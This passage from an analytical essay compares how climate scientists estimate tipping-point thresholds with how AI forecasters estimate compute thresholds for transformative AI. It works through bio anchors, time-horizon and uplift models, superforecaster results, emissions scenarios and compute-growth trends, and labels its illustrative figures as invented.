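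Varying her weights, as Kriegler and colleagues varied their experts' weights, matters less than it might seem because the range is so wide. With the bell curves assumed above, multiplying the weights of the three lowest-compute anchors by 1.5 and halving the weights of all anchors above the medium-horizon one lowers the median threshold by about one and a half orders of magnitude. The opposite change raises it by about two orders of magnitude. The chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough varies between 13% and 27%.

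### Objections to the anchors

Many critics found the anchors arbitrary, and the evolution anchor's inclusion of worms drew particular attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, didn't trust the anchors either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that the odd anchors hardly matter, because keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

The anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%, and so does everything above it, so the middle of the combined distribution falls close to the middle of that anchor. The ends of the two distributions differ more. With the same bell curves, the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough is about 7% with all the anchors and 3% with the medium-horizon one alone. The chance that the threshold is above 10⁴¹ FLOP is 19% with all the anchors and 3% with the medium-horizon one alone. Cotra's employer mainly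 wanted to know whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, and that depends on the low end of the distribution.

The retrospective also argues that METR's time horizons have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI models can already do tasks that take people hours and the economy hasn't been transformed. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how quickly training gives feedback. If a model learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do hours of work, that is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training can teach a model to do long tasks.

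Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that the compute needed depends on the method, so a new method could make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, but not through steady gains in efficiency. According to the retrospective, no such change had happened in AI by 2026, and the scaling laws had mostly held.

A second reply is that a better method would only lower the threshold. Epoch AI, in a summary of Cotra's report, describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force way to reach transformative AI, so the estimate is a soft upper bound. Karnofsky defends the method on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. If they are right, Cotra's curve is closer to one of Kriegler's lower probabilities than to a best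 estimate, meaning the chance that a given amount of compute is enough is at least as high as the curve indicates, and perhaps much higher.

The bound is soft because training could also turn out to be harder than the scaling laws suggest. When Cotra released the draft, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that many of the inputs weren't pinned down well.

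### Text that people can't tell apart

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* starts from a language model's loss rather than from the brain. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It falls smoothly as training compute grows, towards a floor set by how unpredictable human writing is. The gap between the loss and the floor is the average evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

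Suppose the gap is 0.01 (an invented figure, in units of the natural logarithm). A judge who wants to be sure at odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100) / 0.01, or about 460 tokens. Human judges need more text. If they need 53 times as much, they have to read about 24,000 tokens, which is longer than most scientific papers. A model that can write a whole paper without an expert noticing the difference can presumably do the work. The compute at which the gap becomes small enough for this is an estimate of the threshold, and another soft upper bound, since a model might do useful research while its writing is still recognisable.

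The figure of 53 is the median of Epoch AI's distribution for how much slower human judges are, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI based these numbers on an internal poll and calls this perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, because there was no reliable data on how quickly trained people can spot machine-written text.

The threshold depends heavily on this parameter, because slower judges miss a larger gap and the model then needs less training. Published scaling laws imply that the gap shrinks by roughly 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, lowering the parameter from 290 to 9.84 raises the threshold by more than nine orders of magnitude. The direct approach uses measurements of real models instead of worms and genomes, but its answer still depends heavily on a guess about human readers. An experiment with human judges could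 at least narrow that guess, whereas no experiment would show whether training resembles evolution or childhood.

### Thresholds set by time horizons

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses benchmarks instead of comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it and the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that trends in what AI models can do are now better evidence. The first capability the group forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.

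To set the compute threshold for an Automated Coder, forecasters first guess what time horizon it would need, then extend the relationship between time horizon and effective compute to that horizon. In an example with invented numbers, models have a horizon of two hours and an Automated Coder needs one of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The horizon must then double about ten times. If each doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, the threshold is about three orders of magnitude away.

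But the doublings may not all take the same amount of compute. The threshold is two orders of magnitude away if each doubling needs 10% less compute than the one before, and almost five if each needs 10% more. The group expects doublings to get easier, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity.

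METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for depending so heavily on its assumption about how the difficulty of doublings changes. That parameter, one of 33, can by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters.

The required horizon is also a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at 80% reliability. In the invented example, with equal doublings, this change lowers the compute threshold by about half an order of magnitude. Making doublings easier or harder shifts the threshold much more.

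A time horizon also depends on which tasks people choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted only hours or days on the same kind of task. Models could therefore have already passed a one-year threshold or still be far from it, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

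### Thresholds set by research automation

By August 2026, the group itself described these weaknesses as huge. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

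The forecasters' favourite measure was uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In the simplest version of the forecast, u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

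Both the required uplift and the present uplift are uncertain. The full model's median for the required uplift is 32 rather than 20. A METR study found a present uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an internal survey. The table gives the number of months until an Automated Coder for each combination of required and present uplift, assuming a five-month doubling time.

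| Present uplift | Months if 20 is enough | Months if it takes 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 |

The predicted date moves by about four months when the threshold changes and by up to 31 months when the starting point changes. Climate scientists are rarely this unsure of their starting point, since they know present warming to within about a tenth of a degree. Forecasters who choose a measure closer to the capability extrapolate less, but they may not know the measure's current value.

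The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Each author then weighted the methods, much as Cotra had weighted the anchors, and adjusted the result by judgement. The final forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Eli Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Although all three used the same model, their upper bounds differed by up to 40 years, compared with five months for their lower bounds.

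The newest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), focused on a more demanding capability, the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI ones. One method extrapolates "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI matches the best human researcher. Another extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated. Most of the simple extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one based on employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

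They also updated the full model with new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and the group took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure, and among those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method uses how fast AI is approaching the threshold as well as the fact that nobody has yet crossed it, which was all Cotra had used.

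Even the most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The futures that fit the evidence therefore came from the edge of the earlier distribution, and they may fit for the wrong reasons. The group couldn't tell which of its assumptions were mistaken.

### Asking a panel about compute

None of these forecasts uses a panel of experts who were asked how likely an event is at a given level of the control variable, as Kriegler and colleagues asked about warming. The AI Futures Project's 2025 and 2026 versions use its own authors' estimates. Epoch AI polled its staff, but about human judges rather than a capability. Such a survey may exist, but none has become a standard source for AI forecasts as Kriegler's has for climate models.

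The closest large attempt to forecast these thresholds was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Hadshar, who compared the results with Cotra's report, explains that the panel forecast the inputs to the compute trajectory, such as hardware prices and spending. The comparison left Cotra's threshold distribution unchanged.

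Even so, the results suggest that the panel may have doubted that threshold. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 60% chance that enough compute for transformative AI will be available by 2100. In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100 was 2.75%. Cotra's condition for transformative AI is harder to meet, since it requires growth of roughly 30% a year.

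The superforecasters may have put the threshold much higher than Cotra did. They may instead have accepted her threshold but expected regulation or a lack of data to prevent such growth, or they may not have thought about compute at all when they answered. Asking them what capability they expected at a stated level of compute would have helped separate these explanations.

Surveys that ask only for a date have the same problem, and their results also change with the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project notes that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI in a 2023 survey was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

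A question about compute would need more conditions than Kriegler's questions about warming. It would have to specify which year's algorithms to assume, how much compute the model can use when it answers, and how long researchers have to find a training method that works. Cotra allowed two to five years for that search. Without a time limit, one expert might picture the first training run of that size and another the hundredth.

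## Combining thresholds with emissions scenarios and compute trends

A threshold distribution gives the chance that a certain amount of warming is enough to trigger a tipping point, or that a certain amount of compute is enough to produce a capability. To estimate the chance that the world will reach that amount, forecasters also need a trajectory for warming or compute. Climate scientists usually calculate a trajectory for each emissions scenario and give a separate probability for each. AI forecasters usually project spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and give a date.

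### From emissions to a count of crossings

Deutloff and colleagues started with five emissions scenarios, from SSP1-1.9, in which emissions fall fastest, to SSP5-8.5, in which they are highest. The second number in each name is roughly the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre.

They converted the emissions into temperatures with FaIR, a climate model with only six equations. The warming from a given amount of emissions is uncertain because scientists don't know the exact climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms when CO₂ doubles. It is probably between 2.5 and 4 °C. For each scenario, they ran 5,000 versions of FaIR, each with a different climate response and all constrained by the warming observed so far.

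The thresholds came from probability curves fitted to the 2022 ranges, with the ends of each range as the 5th and 95th percentiles. A program tried 17 types of curve for each tipping point and kept the closest fit. It chose log-normal curves for eight tipping points, triangular curves for four, normal curves for three and a lopsided type called Gompertz for one. Each run drew one threshold at random from each of the 16 curves.

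The probability of a tipping point is the share of runs that trigger it. Suppose that in one run warming levels off at 2.6 °C, and the thresholds drawn are 1.9 °C for Greenland and 4.4 °C for the AMOC (invented figures). That run triggers Greenland's tipping point but not the AMOC's. If 4,650 of the 5,000 runs trigger Greenland's, its probability is 93%. This calculation uses simulation to approximate the formula for an uncertain trajectory. With so many runs, random variation in the draws typically shifts a probability by less than one percentage point, so any serious error must come from the assumptions.

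One such error is in FaIR. In the version Deutloff and colleagues used, 5% of the climate sensitivities are above 6.6 °C, while the IPCC puts the 95th percentile at 5 °C. They accept that this may make their probabilities slightly too high.

### When warming peaks and falls back

Instantaneous triggering, as Deutloff and colleagues call it, counts even a brief crossing of the threshold. Equilibrium triggering counts a crossing only if warming is still above the threshold in the last century of the run. Ignoring interactions between tipping elements, the true probability lies between the probabilities these two rules give. The table gives the averages over all 16 tipping points.

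| Emissions scenario | Equilibrium triggering | Instantaneous triggering |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 11% | 26% |
| SSP1-2.6 | 26% | 37% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 62% | 64% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 91% | 91% |
| SSP5-8.5 | 95% | 95% |

Multiplying the average probability of triggering by 16, the number of tipping points, gives the expected number triggered. Under equilibrium triggering, that is about ten for SSP2-4.5 and fewer than two for SSP1-1.9.

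The probabilities behind the average vary widely. Under SSP2-4.5, five tipping points have a probability above 90%: Greenland, West Antarctica, coral reefs, abrupt permafrost thaw and Barents Sea ice. The East Antarctic ice sheet, which holds far more ice than Greenland, is below 10%. Since the average gives every tipping point equal weight, it measures how many the world would trigger rather than how much damage they would do.

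The two rules give different results only in the two lowest-emissions scenarios, where the temperature peaks this century and then falls before it settles. In most runs of the other scenarios, the temperature keeps rising, so the final temperature is also the highest.

If warming peaks at 1.7 °C and settles at 1.2 °C (invented figures), the log-normal curve for Greenland gives a 62% chance of triggering under the instantaneous rule and 29% under the equilibrium rule. The difference of 33 percentage points is the chance that the threshold lies between those two temperatures, so that warming exceeds it only temporarily.

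Fast tipping elements, such as coral reefs, are probably closer to the instantaneous figure, and slow ones, such as ice sheets, to the equilibrium figure. Other researchers have used each element's tipping time to estimate how long temperatures can overshoot its threshold without tipping it. Deutloff and colleagues thought this premature. Tipping time is how long an element takes to change from one state to the other, but whether it withstands an overshoot depends on how quickly it recovers from a disturbance. Nobody has established how the two are related, and the tipping time itself is unknown for at least four of the 16 elements.

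The equilibrium figures also depend on emissions centuries from now. The scenarios are based on economic models only until 2100, and on simple conventions after that. So the 11% for SSP1-1.9 partly reflects a convention about emissions in the 2300s.

Most of these probabilities are higher than the ones experts gave Kriegler and colleagues in 2005 and 2006. Economists later converted the experts' intervals for 2 to 4 °C of warming into single averages. The equilibrium probabilities for SSP2-4.5 are 39% for the AMOC, compared with an expert average of 22%, 93% for Greenland (52%), 96% for West Antarctica (34%) and 44% for the Amazon (48%). Deutloff and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to newer evidence, such as observed ice loss and signs that climate models make the AMOC too stable. The comparison is rough because the experts gave intervals, and only for warming up to 2200.

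### How much the shape of the curve matters

The software couldn't always find a curve that passed through all three points. For West Antarctica, the 2022 range is 1 to 3 °C with a best estimate of 1.5 °C, but the fitted curve reaches its 95th percentile at 2.3 °C. A log-normal curve with the right median and 95th percentile would put the chance of having crossed the threshold at 2.3 °C at about 84%, which raises the chance that the threshold is still higher from 5% to 16%. However, its 5th percentile would be too low, at 0.75 °C instead of 1 °C.

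The fits for the East Antarctic subglacial basins and Labrador Sea convection also reach 95% at too low a temperature, 4.6 °C instead of 6 °C for the basins and 3.1 °C instead of 3.8 °C for convection. Deutloff and colleagues found this acceptable because the original ranges were "somewhat speculative" too. The error probably matters little for West Antarctica under SSP2-4.5, because both curves are above 90% by 2.8 °C.

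The choice of probability curve for a threshold matters more when warming is low. In *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management*, Iseri, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance of passing Greenland's threshold by 2100 under different policy targets, once with a log-normal curve centred on 1.6 °C and once with a uniform distribution, which makes every threshold from 1 to 4 °C equally likely.

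With a target of 1.5 °C, the log-normal gave a 24.8% chance and the uniform distribution 13.6%. With a target of 2 °C, the figures were 44.5% and 26.4%, and with no climate policy they were 88.1% and 77.6%. The uniform distribution gives lower chances because its midpoint is 2.5 °C, almost a degree above the log-normal's centre. For the 1.5 °C target, the log-normal's estimate is almost twice as high as the uniform distribution's, even though both cover the same range.

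For Arctic summer sea ice, switching between normal and uniform probability curves hardly changed the estimated chance of crossing the threshold. Iseri and colleagues defined this threshold as the warming at which the Arctic is nearly ice-free in September, with a range of 1.95 to 2.95 °C. With the 1.5 °C target, the chance was 2.7% with a normal curve and 3% with a uniform one. The results were close because the range was narrow and symmetrical, so both curves had the same centre and could not differ much.

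### A fixed threshold or a yearly risk

Economists call the yearly chance of tipping, which some of them use in place of a fixed threshold, a hazard rate. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, assume no risk below a warming of T₀ and let λ set how fast the risk rises above it. Multiplying the years together gives

P(tipped by year t) = 1 − exp(−λD),

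where D is the total number of degree-years above T₀. Fifty years at one degree above T₀ count the same as a hundred years at half a degree.

Modelling tipping with a hazard rate instead of a fixed threshold can reverse a policy conclusion. Suppose one world warms to 2 °C for 50 years and then returns to 1 °C, while another warms to 1.5 °C and stays there for 200 years. Under a hazard rate with T₀ at 1 °C and an invented λ of 0.01, the first world has a 39% chance of tipping and the second 63%, so the short, high peak is safer. With the fixed-threshold curve for Greenland and instantaneous triggering, the chances are 76% and 50%, so the longer, lower warming is safer.

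Cai and colleagues preferred the hazard rate partly because temperatures go up and down. With a fixed threshold and no allowance for overshoot, one warm year could tip an ice sheet even if the next year was cooler. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) reports that Lontzek and others also argued that feedbacks strengthen gradually as the planet warms and never switch on all at once. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a threshold, because a loop gain that rises smoothly from 0.8 to 1.2 still passes 1 at a definite temperature.

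Expert surveys can't settle whether the hazard rate or the fixed threshold is right. Cai and colleagues set their hazard rate from a summary of surveys that included the one by Kriegler and colleagues. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance of tipping if warming averages two degrees above T₀ for 200 years. That is 400 degree-years, so λ is about 0.0013. If the same warming lasts another 200 years, the total chance rises to 64% with the hazard rate but stays at 40% with a fixed threshold. The expert's answer fits both because the question covered only the first 200 years.

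If the threshold for an AI capability is fixed, forecasters can learn from training runs that fail to reach it, as Cotra did with AlphaStar. Even at a constant level of compute, there is also something like a yearly risk of crossing the threshold, since researchers could find a better training method at any time. Most forecasters count such discoveries as algorithmic progress and so include them in the trajectory.

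### Spending, chip prices and algorithms

The AI equivalent of an emissions scenario is a forecast of three inputs:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain.

According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every 2.5 years from 2025 and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Because these three factors multiply, their doubling rates add, so the effective compute of the largest training run would double 1.1 to 1.3 times a year, which is 2.1- to 2.5-fold annual growth.

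Cotra didn't expect this to last. She forecast that spending on one training run would level off at about 1% of the economy of the richest country and then grow with it, at about 3% a year. If the other two inputs kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would then grow only 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year. She considered her chip-price forecast the least robust, especially after 2040, because it depended on technologies such as optical computing that might not work.

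The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more cautious about spending and hardware. Their median forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years and prices would halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic about algorithms, forecasting that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, but the question they answered covered only image recognition. The spending forecast accounted for more of the difference in results than any other input.

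### How the 2020 forecast went wrong

Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had assumed. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they had expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, but the actual rate was 3-fold. Dividing their 3.6-fold growth in effective compute by 1.3 implies that they expected physical compute to grow 2.8-fold a year, whereas it actually grew 3.6-fold. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices fairly well but didn't allow for longer training runs.

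The medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the originally assumed growth rate, reaching it takes 21 years, until 2041. Cotra's median was later, about 2050, partly because she expected spending to slow down. Correcting only the rate for physical compute shortens the 21 years to 17, correcting only the rate for algorithms shortens them to between 12 and 13, and correcting both shortens them to 11.

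John Crox calculated in 2025 that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the corrected figures. The model also includes AI that speeds up AI research, which had already brought the median forward by ten years. The retrospective describes the corrected date as encouraging because it matches what many forecasters now think. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that the date is correct, and the calculation relies on the assumption that a growth rate measured over about five years will continue.

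Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Critics also focused mostly on other parts. The blogger Nostalgebraist, for example, argued that the whole forecast depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, and mentioned algorithms only as an aside.

Cotra's model used a wide distribution for the threshold but single values for key rates, such as how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that the single values made the model overconfident and should have been distributions that change over time.

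A small change to the formula shows what this does. Let d be the distance to the median threshold in orders of magnitude, σ the threshold's standard deviation, μ the expected growth per year and s the standard deviation of that growth rate. Then

P(crossed by t) = Φ( (μt − d) / √(σ² + s²t²) ).

If the threshold is 11.5 orders of magnitude away, with a standard deviation (σ) of 3, and growth is certain to be 0.56 orders of magnitude (3.6-fold) a year, the chance of crossing within ten years is about 2%. If the growth rate instead has a standard deviation (s) of 0.25, an invented value, the chance is about 6%. After ten years, uncertainty about growth contributes 2.5 orders of magnitude, almost as much as uncertainty about the threshold, and its share keeps rising. Cotra's model gave only an 8% chance that compute would be sufficient by 2030. Using distributions for the growth rates would have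 raised that figure and might have shown that this neglected input mattered most.

Deutloff and colleagues did what Hobbhahn asked for, at least for the physics, since every run had its own climate sensitivity and thresholds. For emissions, they used five scenarios instead of a distribution.

### Compute growth in 2026

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023 but is still fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly 6-fold, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between two generations of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,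 note that the supplier Broadcom recently doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips in one quarter.

According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales. Both figures can be right because the total still reflects the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate. It may already have done so, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

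Li's main finding is that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. A forecaster who looks only at training compute would miss this growth.

The largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the supply only 2.5-fold, the largest run will need ten times its present share of the world's chips after about six years, unless runs get longer. Once growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute will grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, if algorithms still improve 3-fold. Effective compute would then take 5.7 years to grow by five orders of magnitude, instead of 4.9. If algorithmic improvement also slowed to 2-fold a year, because researchers had less compute for experiments, the same growth would take 7.2 years.

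In an earlier essay, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because bigger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and finishing. Investors also want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

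The same essay gives reasons for doubt. The company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government in a hurry could pay for several steps at once. Companies can also keep training runs growing for a year or two by moving chips from other work.

There was little sign of the slowdown in spending by late 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3-fold a year. But the argument for a slowdown was mostly about projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and averages over several years can hide a recent change.

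### Scenarios and single dates

The 62% figure for SSP2-4.5 means that the world would trigger about ten tipping points if emissions followed that scenario. It is a conditional estimate, not a forecast. Governments can compare it with the 26% figure for SSP1-2.6 to see how much the risk would fall if emissions were lower.

An AI forecast such as "2030" combines beliefs about the threshold, technical progress, investors and governments in one number. A policymaker can't tell from it how much later the date would be if, say, large training runs needed a licence. Some AI forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project, for instance, assumes that companies go as fast as they technically can. But this covers only one scenario, and readers can easily miss the assumption.

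The tournament's comparison with Cotra is more like a climate table, because it combines one threshold distribution with several trajectories. Its percentages are the chances that enough compute for transformative AI will be available.

| Source of the inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
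| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% |

However, the rows differ because forecasters disagree. In a table like those used for climate, they would represent different choices that governments or companies could make.

The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that compute is sufficient by each year. The threshold is again assumed to have a median of 10³⁴ FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Ten-fold annual growth since GPT-3 would put effective compute in 2026 at about 10²⁹ FLOP, and nobody has crossed the threshold yet.

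| Scenario from 2026 | Growth per year | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute frozen, slow algorithms | 1.5-fold | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| Training compute frozen, algorithms as now | 3-fold | 11% | 38% | 70% |
| Training compute doubles each year, algorithms as now | 6-fold | 23% | 74% | 97% |
| Recent trend continues | 10.7-fold | 35% | 92% | over 99% |

Freezing the size of training runs lowers the chance of crossing the threshold by 2035 from 92% to either 38% or 8%, depending on algorithmic progress. Governments could enforce a freeze by counting chips and inspecting data centres, but they would find it much harder to restrict algorithmic progress. Before anyone relies on such a policy, it may therefore be most useful for researchers to find out how much algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

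Effective compute keeps growing in all four scenarios, so slower growth only delays the crossing of a threshold. A policy that slows AI has the same effect unless it also stops algorithmic progress.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains a real example of a conditional estimate. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish how they use their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and limit the share that goes into making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

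That estimate is plausible. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so the cap cuts that amount by a factor of 4.3. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the company would return to the old amount in a little over a year. A cap on the share lowers the trajectory once but doesn't slow later growth, apart from any effect on algorithms. Larsen and Dean want to use the year to put a more lasting policy in place, and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

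Scenarios are less useful to people who can't influence the trajectory. A coastal city planning a sea wall needs the overall probability of losing Greenland's ice rather than one for each scenario. Deutloff and colleagues partly meet this need by noting that SSP2-4.5 is closest to current policies, for which three outside estimates of warming by 2100 range from 2.6 to 2.8 °C. AI forecasters could likewise publish probabilities for every scenario and mark the scenario they think most likely.

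### After the threshold

*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) warns that the phrase "tipping point" can mislead people into expecting a sudden change. The change can be slow. Iseri and colleagues assumed that Greenland tips at 1.6 °C and compared a target of 2 °C, which crosses that threshold, with one of 1.5 °C, which barely touches it. The difference in sea level was 7 cm in 2100, 57 cm in 2300 and 1.86 metres in the year 3000.

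Economic models often impose all the damage from a tipping point in the year it tips. Cai and colleagues instead let the damage grow in stages, each starting at a random time, because Greenland's ice would take more than 300 years to melt. They also treated the size of the final damage as unknown. Losses this century are therefore hard to predict even when tipping is highly likely.

With AI the delay comes before the event rather than after it, because somebody still has to find a training method that works, collect the data, pay for the run and be allowed to do it. The chance that the system exists by a certain year is

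P(built by t) = P(compute sufficient by t) × P(built by t, given sufficient compute).

Cotra's model estimates the first factor. Readers who treat the result as a date for transformative AI are assuming that the second factor is close to one.

The superforecasters probably didn't accept Cotra's compute threshold. With their own inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of sufficient compute by 2070. But when the organisers asked them directly about transformative AI by that year, their median was 3.75% if it is defined as economic growth above 15%, and 13% if it is defined as AI that can cheaply replace human workers. If they had accepted the threshold, the second factor, the chance of transformative AI given sufficient compute, would be about 11% under the first definition and 37% under the second. Their answers also weren't fully consistent, since they gave a 3% chance of growth above 15%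 by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for the same event by 2070.

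## When crossing one threshold brings others closer

Crossing one threshold can bring another closer in two ways. It can raise the control variable, as when thawing permafrost releases carbon and warms the planet, which brings every tipping point closer. It can also lower the other threshold. Meltwater from Greenland, which mostly affects the AMOC, weakens the sinking that drives it, so the AMOC might collapse at a lower temperature if Greenland is losing ice. Some links are protective, since an AMOC collapse would cool Greenland and help its ice survive.

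As in the climate, crossing one AI threshold can bring others closer in two ways. A model that helps researchers find better algorithms raises effective compute, which brings all capabilities closer. One that checks mathematical proofs could supply training data that lowers the threshold for mathematics but does little for other work.

### Links between tipping elements

In their survey, Kriegler and colleagues also asked how triggering one tipping point would change the chance of triggering another later. Their five events make 20 ordered pairs. For 12 of these pairs, most respondents saw some effect, and for seven of the 12, most expected the first event to make the second more likely.

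The experts gave each effect as a factor, so a factor of 2 turns a 20% chance into 40%. One factor can't hold at every level of warming, because doubling a 60% chance would give 120%. Kriegler and colleagues still asked for only one per pair, to keep the question simple. Some of the links are speculative, and for two of them only one or two experts could describe a mechanism.

Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, built these links into a simplified model of Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon. Each element has a state x, which is about −1 when it is intact and +1 when it has tipped. The state changes according to

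τ · dx/dt = −x³ + x + 0.385 · T/Θ + d · Σ (s/10)(xⱼ + 1),

where T is global warming, Θ is the element's threshold and τ sets how slowly it changes. The last term adds up the links from the other elements. Each link has a strength s, taken from the survey, and d scales all the links together.

Without links, the intact state disappears once T passes Θ. A link has almost no effect while the other element is intact, because xⱼ + 1 is close to zero. After the other element tips, xⱼ + 1 is about 2. With invented values of 2 for s and 0.2 for d, the link adds 0.08. That is about a fifth of 0.385, so the threshold falls by the same fraction, and an AMOC threshold of 4 °C would drop to about 3.2 °C.

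Möller and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and link strengths. They ran each combination with 11 values of d in ten scenarios, each with nine temperature paths, for a total of 990,000 runs. The tipping risk is the share of runs in which at least one of the four elements has tipped. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about how much the planet warms.

| Scenario | Median peak warming | Tipping risk by 2300 |
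|---|---|---|
| Policies of 2020 until 2100, then a return to 1.5 °C | 3.3 °C | 45% (23–71%) |
| Pledges of 2020 until 2100, then a return to 1.5 °C | 2.7 °C | 30% (10–56%) |
| Net zero by 2100, return to 1.5 °C by 2215 | 1.7 °C | 4% (0–24%) |
| Net zero and return to 1.5 °C, both by 2100 | 1.7 °C | 2% (up to 10%) |

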